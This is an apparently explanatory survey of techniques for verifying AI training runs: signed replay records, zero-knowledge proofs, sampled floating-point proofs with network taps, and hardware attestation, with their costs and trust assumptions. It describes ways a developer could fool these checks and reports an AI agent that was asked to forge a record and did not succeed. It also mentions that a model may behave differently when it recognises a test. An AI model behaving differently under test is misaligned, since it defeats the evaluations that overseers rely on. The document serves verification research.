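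### Training Witnesses: an entry for every step

*Training Witnesses*, by Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma, moves the replay onto the developer's own machines. A protected program runs beside the training code, records every step and immediately repeats a few of them on the same chips, which avoids the differences between types of GPU. The verifier reads the finished record on an ordinary processor without repeating any training.

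The record begins with hashes of the starting weights, the optimizer's state and the code for one training step. It also contains a random number that the protected program generates for that run only. The program measures the size of the code, because a developer could otherwise hide training data inside it. For each step, the program then does the following:

1. Before the update, record fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's state and the batch of data.
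2. After the update, record fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer's state.
3. Draw a random-looking number from a hash of the run's own number, the earlier record and the new fingerprints. This number decides whether to check the step. In the main tests, the program checked 1% of steps.
4. To check a step, run the declared code again on the same inputs. Compare the new fingerprint of the weights, the whole of the optimizer's state and one randomly chosen weight with the recorded results.
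5. Add a hash of the previous entry and sign the new one.

The developer must commit to the result of a step before finding out whether the program will check it. An abandoned run counts as a failure, so a developer can't keep restarting until the draws are favourable. The program uses each signing key once and derives the next key from it. Changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes, and the key for signing a replacement has expired.

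The verifier checks the signatures and the random draws, and confirms that each step starts with the same fingerprints the previous step ended with. The fingerprint of the finished model must also appear in the record. The verifier needs to know the starting weights, but the record does not show how the developer obtained them. For a fine-tuned model, the chain of trust from the previous section would still have to cover the earlier training.

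### How the fingerprints work

Recording the weights in full at every step would take too much time and space. The program instead multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the result. With only two weights, the multiplication could look like this:

r = 0.6 · w₁ + 0.8 · w₂

Changing either weight alone changes r. To keep r the same, a cheat would have to change both weights in the right proportion, for example by adding 0.4 to w₁ and subtracting 0.3 from w₂.

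In a real model, the multiplication turns each row of weights into a shorter list of l numbers. Changing l or fewer weights in a row always alters this list, and therefore the fingerprint. A change to more than l weights can leave the fingerprint unaltered, but the more weights it affects, the more likely the program is to find it by comparing a randomly chosen weight.

The fingerprint of the optimizer's state only shows that the state at the end of one step is the same as at the start of the next. It uses several rounds of hashing with fresh secret numbers. Each round has at most a one in two chance of missing a difference, so the chance that all 20 rounds miss it is less than one in a million.

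The program hashes the data in two ways. A cryptographic hash fixes the exact contents of the batch. A faster rolling hash covers every sequence of consecutive tokens of a set length. Someone with a passage at least that long can hash it and search the record for it. The same hashes support exclusion queries, which check whether the developer left a passage out of training.

### What the theorems guarantee

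Liu and Sharma prove two main properties. Completeness means that the verifier always accepts the record of an honest run. Soundness limits the chance of accepting a false one. If k steps do not follow from the declared code, the verifier accepts the record with a probability of at most

(1 − p · g / N)^k

Here p is the chance that the program checks a step, N is the number of weights in the model, and g is the smallest number of weights that a change can affect without altering the fingerprint. The formula leaves out the negligible chance that someone breaks the cryptography. The soundness theorem also covers a developer who trains honestly and then presents a different model, which the verifier would accept with only negligible probability.

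The guarantee against altered steps is weak for large models. Suppose a model has 2 billion weights in rows of 4,000, the fingerprint keeps 40 numbers per row, and the program checks 1% of steps. A hidden change to a single row could affect as few as 41 weights, and the guaranteed chance of catching it is about 2 in 10 billion for each altered step. If the change affected every row, the guaranteed chance would be about 1 in 10,000.

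Changes that alter the fingerprint are much easier to catch, because they fail whenever the program checks the step. Each altered step therefore has the full 1% chance of being caught, and the sampling arithmetic from the previous section applies.

The proof for the weights also assumes exact arithmetic, but real comparisons have to allow for rounding. Liu and Sharma therefore rely on experiments to show how well the fingerprint works in practice.

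### Tests from 100 million to 2 billion parameters

The largest model in the tests had 2.02 billion parameters, split across two H100 GPUs. With checks on 1% of steps, training took at most 19% longer than usual and used at most 11% more memory. In a short test on a model with 100 million parameters, the training loss was exactly the same with and without the system.

Much of the extra time comes from copying the optimizer's state to main memory, in case the program has to repeat the step. A developer could copy the state less often and check a step by repeating the training since the last copy. By Liu and Sharma's formula, copying about every 14 steps adds the least time if copying the state takes as long as repeating a step and the program checks 1% of steps.

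In other tests, Liu and Sharma secretly replaced, added or removed training text. The checks caught these changes almost every time when the amount of text changed was enough, according to earlier research, to poison a model. The checks were also almost certain to catch random changes to the weights.

Liu and Sharma also tried to change how a finished model with 100 million parameters responded to chosen texts while keeping its fingerprint the same. The fingerprint revealed every change that meaningfully affected the model's outputs. This suggests that the hidden changes in the theorem's worst case are hard to exploit, although a better method or a larger model might make this easier.

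### The protected program

All these results assume that the developer cannot alter the program that signs the record. A developer who took control of it could have it sign false entries, and the verifier would find nothing wrong with the signatures or hashes.

In their proofs, Liu and Sharma assume a cryptographic system that proves the program ran correctly. Their working version uses a faster alternative called white-box cryptography, which hides the keys in deliberately obscure code on the developer's computer. They assume that the developer cannot imitate this code, extract it or change it without spoiling the record. The program also runs in the same Python environment as the developer's code, and they describe the safeguards against interference there as best-effort.

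Liu and Sharma gave an AI agent running the Kimi K3 model a copy of the software and asked it to produce a false record that the verifier would accept. It had not succeeded after eight hours. But they did not commission a full professional security audit, and a company or government could study the program for months on machines it fully controls. They built the system mainly so that researchers could back up their published results, and they run a public leaderboard for this purpose. Researchers have less to gain from breaking the program than a developer hiding a forbidden run, so the current version is better suited to checking research results than to arms-control inspections.

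## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replay exposes the weights and the data to a verifier, and *Training Witnesses* relies on a program that the developer might break. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer keeps the weights and data private, and the verifier relies on mathematics instead. The developer publishes commitments to the data and to the weights before and after training, along with a file proving that the declared calculation leads from one to the other. Anyone can check the file in milliseconds to seconds, but producing it takes much longer. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey of the overhead of such proofs, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) estimate that proving one fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

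These proofs are complete and sound in the same sense as the records in *Training Witnesses*. They are also zero-knowledge, which means that they reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Cryptographers test this by asking whether a program that has never had the secrets could produce messages that nobody can feasibly tell apart from the real ones. If it could, the real messages can't have leaked anything. (The program manages this because it may choose the verifier's random challenges itself. A real developer can't, so the trick is no help in cheating.)

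### Turning a training step into equations

The proof systems work with whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime, and results wrap round when they reach p. With p = 101, for example, 60 + 50 = 9. Cryptographers call this a finite field. The proofs rely on its arithmetic being exact.

To fit a model's decimals into the field, the developer multiplies them by a fixed scale and rounds. At a scale of 1,000, 0.25 becomes 250 and 0.4 becomes 400. Their product is 100,000, and dividing by the scale gives 100, which stands for 0.1.

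The training step then becomes a long list of equations, called constraints, that link the old weights, the batch, every intermediate result and the new weights. The simplest update rule needs one constraint per weight, w′ = w − η · g, and most of the work is proving that g is the right gradient. The developer has to supply every intermediate value as a private input, which takes a lot of memory. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes in total. The computation fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

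The developer commits to each table of numbers using a scheme that is more flexible than a Merkle tree. The scheme treats the table as a polynomial that passes through the table's entries. The developer can later reveal the polynomial's value at any point, including points that don't correspond to an entry, and prove that the value is correct.

Matrix products make up most of the computation in a training step. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a matrix product without recomputing it. For example, the developer might claim that the row (2, 3) times the column (4, 5) is 2 · 4 + 3 · 5 = 23.

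1. The row becomes the polynomial a(x) = 2 + x and the column becomes b(x) = 4 + x. Each gives its first entry at x = 0 and its second at x = 1.
2. The developer sends g(x) = a(x) · b(x) = 8 + 6x + x². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 15 = 23.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and works out g(10) = 168.
4. The developer opens the commitments at 10 and shows that a(10) = 12 and b(10) = 14. Since 12 · 14 = 168, the verifier accepts.

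A developer who claimed 24 would have to send a different polynomial, such as 8 + 7x + x², which passes the check in step 2 but gives 178 at x = 10. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so if the verifier picks x at random from about two billion numbers, the false claim goes undetected about once in a billion tries. Many systems use fields so large that the chance is practically zero.

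A longer sum takes more rounds, each of which halves the number of terms left. A sum of 4,096 products takes 12. The verifier doesn't have to check the entries of a matrix product C = A · B one by one, either. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, treat each matrix as a polynomial in its row and column positions, so that one equation covers the whole product:

C(u, v) = Σ A(u, w) · B(w, v)

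Here u and v are random points and the sum runs over w, the index that A and B share. If any entry of C is wrong, the equation fails for nearly every choice of u and v. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while the developer's extra work for the sumcheck grows only as n².

The values opened in step 4 would reveal a little about the private numbers, so zero-knowledge versions hide them behind further commitments. The developer can do without a live verifier by hashing its own messages and using the result as the random challenge. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later.

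Some functions in a model, such as the softmax that turns scores into probabilities, are awkward to write as sums and products. For these the two sides agree on a public table of every allowed pair of input and output, with each pair coded as a number. The developer then proves that every pair in the calculation comes from the table. Say the table holds the codes 1, 4 and 9, and the calculation used 4, 4 and 9. The developer commits to how often it used each entry (0, 2 and 1 times), the verifier picks a random β, and they check that

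1/(β+4) + 1/(β+4) + 1/(β+9) = 0/(β+1) + 2/(β+4) + 1/(β+9)

A pair from outside the table, coded as 5, would add 1/(β+5) to the left-hand side, and no set of counts could then make the two sides equal except at a few values of β.

The same tools can prove the gradient calculation, which involves more matrix products and needs tables for the derivatives. To cover a whole run, the proof for each step must start from the commitment to the weights that the previous proof ended with. The developer can then fold two proofs into one by proving that both passed verification, and repeat this until one is left. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, folded 10,000 step proofs into one in under nine minutes on four GPUs. The final proof for a full run was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in a fifth of a second.

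### Three claims that share a name

Researchers use "proof of training" for statements that would tell a regulator quite different things.

In its most literal form, a proof of training shows that the developer computed every update correctly from committed data and committed starting weights. Garg and colleagues first demonstrated such proofs in 2023 on logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Kaizen extended them in 2024 to VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters. For language models, the work so far covers a low-compute form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For example, it might train two thin matrices with 65,536 entries in total instead of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16.8 million. Liao and colleagues' system, now called VeriLoRA, proves that the forward pass, backward pass and update were computed correctly.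 The proof doesn't cover how the frozen model was produced, so the chain of trust for starting weights matters here too.

Akgül and colleagues also prove that each batch came from the committed dataset and that the run respected quotas, such as a cap on medical examples. When they secretly changed the learning rate, the proof failed at once. But the developer's commitment includes the labels that mark an example as medical or give its licence, so a mislabelled document would pass.

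Other proofs show that training had a particular property. Differentially private training limits the influence of any single example by capping the size of its gradient and adding random noise, and a developer can prove that it did both at every step. Allen and colleagues describe a similar proof that a decision tree met fairness constraints during training. They also describe ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves that the committed weights came from the committed data. Auditors can then request any calculation on those weights and data, along with a proof that the result is correct.

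The newest kind concerns only the finished model. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove the score that a checkpoint gets on texts the auditor chooses:

1. The auditor picks a measure, such as the model's loss, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them over.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves the result.

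The developer has to commit before seeing the texts, so it can't tune the model to them. The measure could also be the gap in loss between two groups of texts, to test fairness, or the loss on one passage, since an unusually low loss suggests that the model has memorised it.

Despite its name, zkLLMPoT proves how a model behaves, not how it was trained. A developer who had trained on forbidden data, used ten times the legal amount of computing power or stolen the weights from a rival could produce an equally valid proof. Liang and colleagues deliberately leave out gradients and the optimizer so that the computation needed for a proof doesn't depend on the length of the training run, and they warn against treating the result as a guarantee of safety or provenance. Like other behavioural tests, the scheme is also less reliable when the model recognises the test. An auditor can be certain, without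 handling the weights, that the score belongs to the committed weights, or strictly to a copy of them rounded to integers. But the developer sees the test texts, so the auditor can't keep them secret after their first use.

### What the proofs cost

The figures for VeriLoRA come from Xia and colleagues. Those for Kaizen and Confidential-DPproof, a 2024 system for proving that privacy noise was added during training, come from Liang and colleagues.

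| System | What it proves | Model | Hardware | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Every update | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | – | 882 seconds per update |
| Confidential-DPproof | Privacy noise | Logistic regression, 41,000 parameters | – | 100 hours |
| VeriLoRA | Every LoRA update | 3–13 billion parameters | One Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 122–249 seconds per update |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Every LoRA update, and that batches came from the committed data | Size not reported | 2–4 GPUs with 80 GB each | 16.8–31.2 seconds per update |
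| zkLLMPoT | Score on the auditor's texts | 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | One Nvidia A100 (40 GB) | 41–59 seconds per audit |
| zkLLMPoT | Score on the auditor's texts | 13 billion parameters | One Nvidia A100 (40 GB) | 131 seconds per audit |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the systems differ in precision, text length and level of security. Verifiable Fine-Tuning looks several times faster than VeriLoRA, but we can't tell how much of that is real progress without knowing the size of the model.

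Proving a short fine-tuning run is already possible. At VeriLoRA's slowest rate, one GPU could prove a thousand steps in about three days, and several GPUs could prove different steps at the same time. Pretraining, by contrast, updates every weight, and a large run uses thousands of GPUs for weeks. If the thousandfold ratio held for pretraining, proving a $100 million run would cost $100 billion.

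Liang and colleagues calculated the zkLLMPoT times by timing the main operations separately on made-up numbers of the right dimensions and adding up the results for each model. The 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model is therefore not a measured time for a complete proof on a real model, and it covers a test of only 512 tokens. Committing to the weights takes another 124–142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model, but the developer needs to do this only once per checkpoint.

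### Field arithmetic and GPU arithmetic

Part of the overhead comes from using chips for work they weren't designed to do. GPUs get their speed from multiplying matrices of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Many proof systems need numbers of about 256 bits, and multiplying two of these takes many smaller multiplications. Until very recently, proof software left the GPU's fast matrix units idle.

The mismatch also affects what the proof means. Finite-field arithmetic never rounds, so the order of additions doesn't change the result, as it can on a GPU. All the systems in the table avoid the problem by proving a fixed-point version of the calculation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for a single answer from a finished model but not for training, where the verifier wants to know what the GPUs did. Unless the developer trains in the proof's arithmetic, the proof describes a slightly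 different model from the one the GPUs produced. Akgül and colleagues' fixed-point models were 2–3% worse than ordinary ones on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Rounding also makes the usual shortcuts for checking matrix multiplication unreliable. A quick way to check C = A · B is to choose a random column of numbers r and compare A · (B · r) with C · r, which avoids the full multiplication. A wrong C almost always fails this test in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic a correct C can fail too, because the two sides add the numbers in different orders and so round differently. Researchers are looking for proofs that tolerate limited error, and *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) addresses this problem.

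### Proving sampled steps of a large run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way around both the cost and the mismatch. They would prove the GPU's own floating-point calculation, but only for a sample of the numbers in a sample of training steps. They worked out the costs for a 405-billion-parameter model, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with a training budget of $100 million.

Before training, the developer publishes one fingerprint that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a detailed specification of a training step. The specification lists every layer and operation, the precision, the order of additions and the random seeds. It stays private, so the auditor learns little about the design beyond the number of layers and the rough scale. The auditor then picks random examples from the fingerprinted dataset, and the developer has to run one full step on them and prove that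 it did. This shows that the cluster can run the specified step.

During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step. That comes to about 35 gigabytes of data per step. The developer publishes the roots in a hash chain.

So far all the evidence comes from the developer, who could publish a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. The design therefore adds an independent source of evidence, the network tap. Large runs spread each step over many machines, which constantly exchange partial results. The tap is a device on the link between machines that copies and hashes this data. If the developer later claims that a layer produced certain values, those values must match what the tap recorded.

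In the stronger version, the auditor owns and installs the tap. The weaker version uses network cards that sign their own hashes, which is quicker to deploy but depends on attested hardware. Neither records traffic between GPUs inside the same machine. The bytes that GPUs send one another also have no fixed public format, so somebody has to build a reliable way to match them to the model's numbers. A tap reads the raw traffic, so a developer would want assurance that it keeps only the hashes.

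The checks work much like the random replays described earlier. Before the run, the auditor commits to a secret random number. When training ends, the auditor signs the last entry in the chain and reveals the number, which determines the steps, layers and individual values to check. The developer reloads the weights for each chosen step, reruns the step, and feeds the results into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that can prove it ran a given program correctly. The program confirms that the values match the published hashes, then recalculates the sampled results exactly as the GPU should have, using equations that describe how floating-point numbers round.

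For each matrix product, the program checks 4,605 entries. By the same arithmetic as for random replay, the chance of missing every error is about 10⁻²⁰ if 1% of the entries are wrong. If only one entry in a million is wrong, the chance of finding an error is under 0.5%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the hashes and taps to help catch such small changes, but say they haven't proved it.

Some violations would be easy to find. If a developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, half the steps would use examples from outside the committed dataset, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of those steps. Counting would reveal extra steps, because the taps would record more exchanges than the published chain has entries.

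Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without warning, perhaps once in 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run of this size takes about 10 million GPU-hours, so it would contain roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors. An auditor who sampled one couldn't tell it from tampering, and a dishonest developer could claim that tampering was a chip error.

### Two estimates of the overhead

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would make training 2–10% more expensive, mostly because training must be exactly repeatable. Hashing accounts for another 0.5–1.5%, assuming optimised code. Their current version adds 1.6–3.3%.

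The proofs would cost much less because there would be few of them. Proving a single operation would take about 20 seconds on 1,024 GPUs and cost $12. Proving a full step would take seven hours and cost about $14,000. The proposed schedule for a run of 100,000 steps includes 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 of one or several layers and ten of full steps. Together they would cost about $326,000, or a third of a percent of the budget.

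They contrast this with an estimated overhead of roughly 500,000 times, which they attribute to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

The gap is so large mainly because the new design proves far less. At $14,000 a step, proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training, and even those proofs would cover only a sample of each step's numbers. The guarantee is therefore statistical, like the one from random replay. Its advantage over replay is that the verifier never sees the weights or the data, which could matter a great deal between rival states.

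The new figures are also projections. Apart from the tests of repeatability and hashing, they rest on assumed proving speeds and an estimate of how many constraints each operation needs. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' first target is a tiny model of a million parameters, which they call the riskiest milestone on their list of 13 open problems. If it proved impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. They expect a deployable proof of concept about 36 months after June 2026, provided that work on several of these problems proceeds in parallel. They estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years.

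Even then, the design would cover only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many of the largest models, including China's DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few specialised parts of the network. The model makes these choices as it runs, so the developer can't list them in the specification beforehand. The developer would have to commit to the choices at every step and prove that they followed the routing rule.

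The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning either, because the training data don't exist before the run. The developer would have to prove that each recorded attempt came from the committed model and seed and was scored correctly. If another model did the scoring, that model would also need a verified training history. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with maths and code, where a fixed rule can mark the answers.

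Training spread over several data centres leaves a further gap. The auditor would need a trustworthy tap on every link between sites, and different companies may control those links.

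## Attestation of training code by secure hardware

Attestation takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because the verifier accepts a chip's signature in place of mathematical evidence. The developer trains the model inside a protected area of the hardware, and the hardware signs a statement about the code it loaded there. Nobody has to repeat the training, so the run doesn't need to be exactly repeatable. But the verifier has to trust the chip, its manufacturer and whoever guards the building.

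A trusted execution environment is a protected area that other software on the machine can't read or alter, even when the machine's owner controls that software. Intel's older version, SGX, protects a single program. Its newer version, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so standard training software can run inside it unchanged.

### Remote attestation, step by step

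Remote attestation lets someone at the other end of a network check what a machine is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an overview from the Internet Engineering Task Force, divide it into generating, conveying and evaluating claims about the machine's state. With TDX, it works like this:

1. The owner starts a protected virtual machine. Intel's firmware hashes the software loaded into it, and the resulting hash is called the measurement.
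2. The verifier sends a new random number, the challenge.
3. A program inside the virtual machine puts the challenge into a report, together with any other hashes it has calculated. The processor adds the measurement and seals the report with a key that no software can read.
4. A separate protected program on the same machine checks the seal and signs the report. The signing key never leaves this program, so the owner can't use it to sign anything else.
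5. The verifier checks the signed report.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists the checks in the last step. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the measurement must match a reference value that the verifier trusts, and the challenge must be the recent one. An owner can still load altered code, but the measurement will then differ from the reference value.

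### From loaded code to a training run

A measurement taken at launch covers neither the training data nor the finished weights. To include them, the program in the protected area hashes its inputs as it uses them and its outputs when it finishes, then adds the hashes to the report before the signature. A signed statement about a training run then contains:

- the measurement of the virtual machine
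- the name of the operation, such as training or fine-tuning, and the challenge
- hashes of the model's architecture, the settings, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the data
- a hash of the finished weights

The data and weights themselves stay private, and any number of verifiers can check the same statement later.

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, an early prototype that uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers, to tie the code and data of a fine-tuning run to the resulting weights. AICert worked only for fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's cloud, and no third party had audited it. *Laminator* (2024) used SGX, which protects a program running on an ordinary processor, to produce signed "property cards" for models and datasets. All the computation had to stay inside the protected program, which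 was practical for small classifiers but not for language models.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, January 2026) extends Laminator's approach to language models. It combines an Intel processor running TDX with an Nvidia H100 GPU, which has its own protected mode. The design addresses two problems: the training data may not fit into protected memory, and most of the calculation happens on the GPU.

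### Hashing data that stay on disk

If the dataset fits into protected memory, the program loads it, hashes it once and trains on that copy. Larger datasets stay on an ordinary disk, which the developer controls. Hashing the whole disk file at the start would not prove which data the program trained on, because the developer could change the file after it was hashed and before the training code read it.

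PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment of reading. Training code usually reads records in random order, and an ordinary chain of hashes would give a different result for every order. PAL\*M instead turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together:

M = h(d₁, 1) · h(d₂, 2) · … · h(dₙ, n) mod q

Here dᵢ is the record at position i, h turns a record and its position into a number, and q is a large prime. Suppose q is 101 and three records give the numbers 3, 5 and 7. Multiplying them in any order gives 105, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 101. The actual q is 2,048 bits long, so finding another set of records with the same remainder is infeasible.

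The position numbers prevent substitutions. If the code tries to read record 2 and the disk supplies record 3, the program calculates h(d₃, 2), which does not belong in the expected product. A record that the code reads twice counts twice. The product doesn't depend on the order of the reads, so a verifier who cares about the order has to work it out from the code, the settings and the seed.

Dataset publishers usually provide an ordinary hash, which can't be compared directly with this product. PAL\*M can sign a further statement that both values came from the same data. Producing this statement for 1% of BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels, took 338 seconds. At that rate, the whole collection would take about nine hours, but this would only need to be done once.

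### Attesting the GPU

The GPU measures its own firmware and settings, including whether its protected mode is on, and produces a signed token. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on secret keys, which they use to encrypt everything they send each other. PAL\*M includes the GPU's token in the final statement. If the developer attached an ordinary GPU, the token would be missing and the verifier would reject the statement.

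The researchers tested PAL\*M on one H100 with 94 gigabytes of memory. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on all of BookCorpus, about 74 million records, and used LoRA to fine-tune larger models on about 52,000 instruction-answer pairs. For operations that used a dataset, the times below are for datasets kept on disk.

| Operation | Model | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
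| Preparing 1% of BookCorpus | – | 3.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 60% |
| Calculating statistics for all of BookCorpus | – | 332 minutes | 577 minutes | 74% |
| Training from scratch | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1% |
| Fine-tuning | Gemma 3, 4 billion | 362 minutes | 370 minutes | 2% |
| Compressing the weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12.9 minutes | 13.5 minutes | 5% |
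| Testing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 13% |
| Chat with 50 questions | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3.8 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 13% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of under 11% for common operations. They divide the extra time by the total time with PAL\*M running, so their percentages are smaller than those in the table. Even by that measure, the overhead is slightly above 11% for the exam and the chat, and 38% and 43% for the two dataset operations.

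Hashing takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record for any operation. This adds little to fine-tuning Llama, which takes 311 milliseconds per record, but a lot to a simple count, which takes only about 4 milliseconds. Hashing added less than 0.02% to GPT-2's training time when the dataset fitted into protected memory.

### Larger runs

Both columns of times come from machines with protected mode on, so the difference between them does not include the slowdown from that mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured that slowdown on eight of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. With 16-bit numbers, training took 13% longer for a 41-billion-parameter model and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters. With 8-bit numbers, it took 24% longer for the 41-billion-parameter model. The calculations ran at full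 speed, and all the extra time went on encrypting the data that the GPUs exchanged. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, and they assumed that the hardware was secure.

These results make one objection to attestation outdated. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) described the lack of multi-GPU support as attestation's central limitation. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin system now extends the protection across a rack of 72 GPUs.

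A large run uses thousands of GPUs, however, and the slowdown from protecting traffic between machines is still unclear. On the B200 system, protected mode stops network cards from writing directly to GPU memory. The data must instead pass through the main processors over a slow encrypted path, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect on training.

PAL\*M does not yet cover such runs either. Each machine could sign a statement for its share of the data, and a verifier could multiply the hashes of those shares to get a hash of the whole dataset. But Chantasantitam and colleagues leave open how to check so many statements and what to do if some machines are compromised.

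Developers with older GPUs can combine attestation with random checks. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a protected program on the main processor keeps the model and makes the updates, while an unprotected GPU calculates the gradients. The protected program recalculates a random sample of the GPU's results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) does the checks after the run. The provider commits to hashes of intermediate states during fine-tuning, and the customer can later have a protected program on the provider's side repeat selected blocks. The provider's weights never leave the protected area. Neither design needs a special GPU, but both can miss a small change for the same reasons that replay can.

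### Code that was loaded and code that wrote the output

The measurement describes the virtual machine as it was at launch. Widely used machine-learning libraries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, have had flaws that could let someone change a program's behaviour while it runs. The measurement would still match after such a change, and an output written by other code in the same virtual machine could be attributed to the approved program in the statement. A developer trying to deceive a verifier could deliberately leave such a flaw in its own code.

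The PAL\*M researchers later published a partial remedy. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, describe EVOLVE, which records whether the requested operation, and only that operation, wrote the output. Before deployment, a modified compiler reroutes nearly every instruction that writes to memory through a small monitor in the virtual machine's firmware. It does the same for jumps to addresses that the program works out as it runs. The monitor keeps four flags:

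- the requested operation started
- it finished
- no code made a forbidden write, such as another operation writing to the output
- no code made a forbidden jump

The signed report contains the input, the output and the four flags, and the verifier accepts the report only if every flag equals 1. The researchers used formal methods to prove that the monitor's basic checks are correct, but they did not prove this for the whole monitor.

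EVOLVE is still far from supporting large-scale training. The researchers tested it on decision trees and small neural networks answering requests on an ordinary processor, and the largest model took up 29 megabytes. With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for the trees and 2.13 times as long for the neural networks. The monitor can't track what a GPU writes to its own memory, and Nvidia's drivers need a full operating system, which EVOLVE doesn't yet support. For a large training run, a verifier can check an attestation of the code at launch but can't yet get this kind of evidence about what wrote the weights.

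### What the verifier has to trust

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked PAL\*M's protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for ways to forge or replay messages. The protocol passed, assuming the hardware works as described. A verifier must therefore trust that Intel and Nvidia designed their chips and firmware correctly and kept their signing keys safe. Ansari considers the history of SGX a warning, because researchers repeatedly broke its isolation. PAL\*M leaves defences against leaks through timing and similar side effects to other work.

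The reference values also need a trustworthy source. Intel and Nvidia supply them for their own firmware, but someone else has to supply them for the training software and data. A verifier using outdated reference values could accept firmware with a known flaw.

PAL\*M also leaves physical attacks out of scope. In 2025 researchers published attacks on Intel and AMD server processors showing that the protection can fail when an attacker has physical access to the machine. In its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement, Intel reaffirmed that it considers such attacks out of scope. The announcement's list of processors includes the generations used in the PAL\*M and B200 tests. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for not planning any fix.

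This position makes sense for the product's usual customers. Allen and colleagues explain that the technology defends against hostile software, and that chip vendors offer it together with cloud companies, which look after the machines. A developer that rents computers from an independent cloud company fits this arrangement quite well. But a developer that owns its data centre controls the physical security of the chips meant to constrain it, so the verifier needs some other way to protect them.

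*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests sealed server enclosures and tamper-evident cameras, so that nobody can interfere with a chip without leaving traces. Ansari also thinks tamper evidence is the right standard, because no chip can be expected to withstand every attack by a state, and draws an analogy with nuclear inspections. Inspectors would still have to visit the data centre and look for traces.

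### Why rival states may reject the chips

A government can fine a domestic developer that tampers with its hardware, but it has no such power over a foreign chip company. China, for example, would have to accept signatures from American chips as evidence about both countries' compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that hidden flaws could enter anywhere along the supply chain, including at Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, or the makers of memory and processors. States can't ignore this risk as most customers can, because their adversaries have the skill and motive to exploit it.

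The vendor normally holds the keys used to approve the software that a chip may start. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that it may be possible to give this power to a verifier chosen by the parties. That would remove part of the problem, but the parties would still have to trust the circuits inside the chip.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a separate "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor would monitor how the chip is used and sign the evidence. Its design would be fully open so that every state could examine it. A group of states could jointly set the rules it enforces. Open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, could be a starting point.

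If the guarantee processor's design is open, states would only have to check, using samples, that the finished processors match the published plans. The AI chip could remain proprietary. But Ansari notes that nobody has worked out how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip's data traffic, and that adequate physical security could take several years to develop. Existing open processors are also far too slow to do the training.

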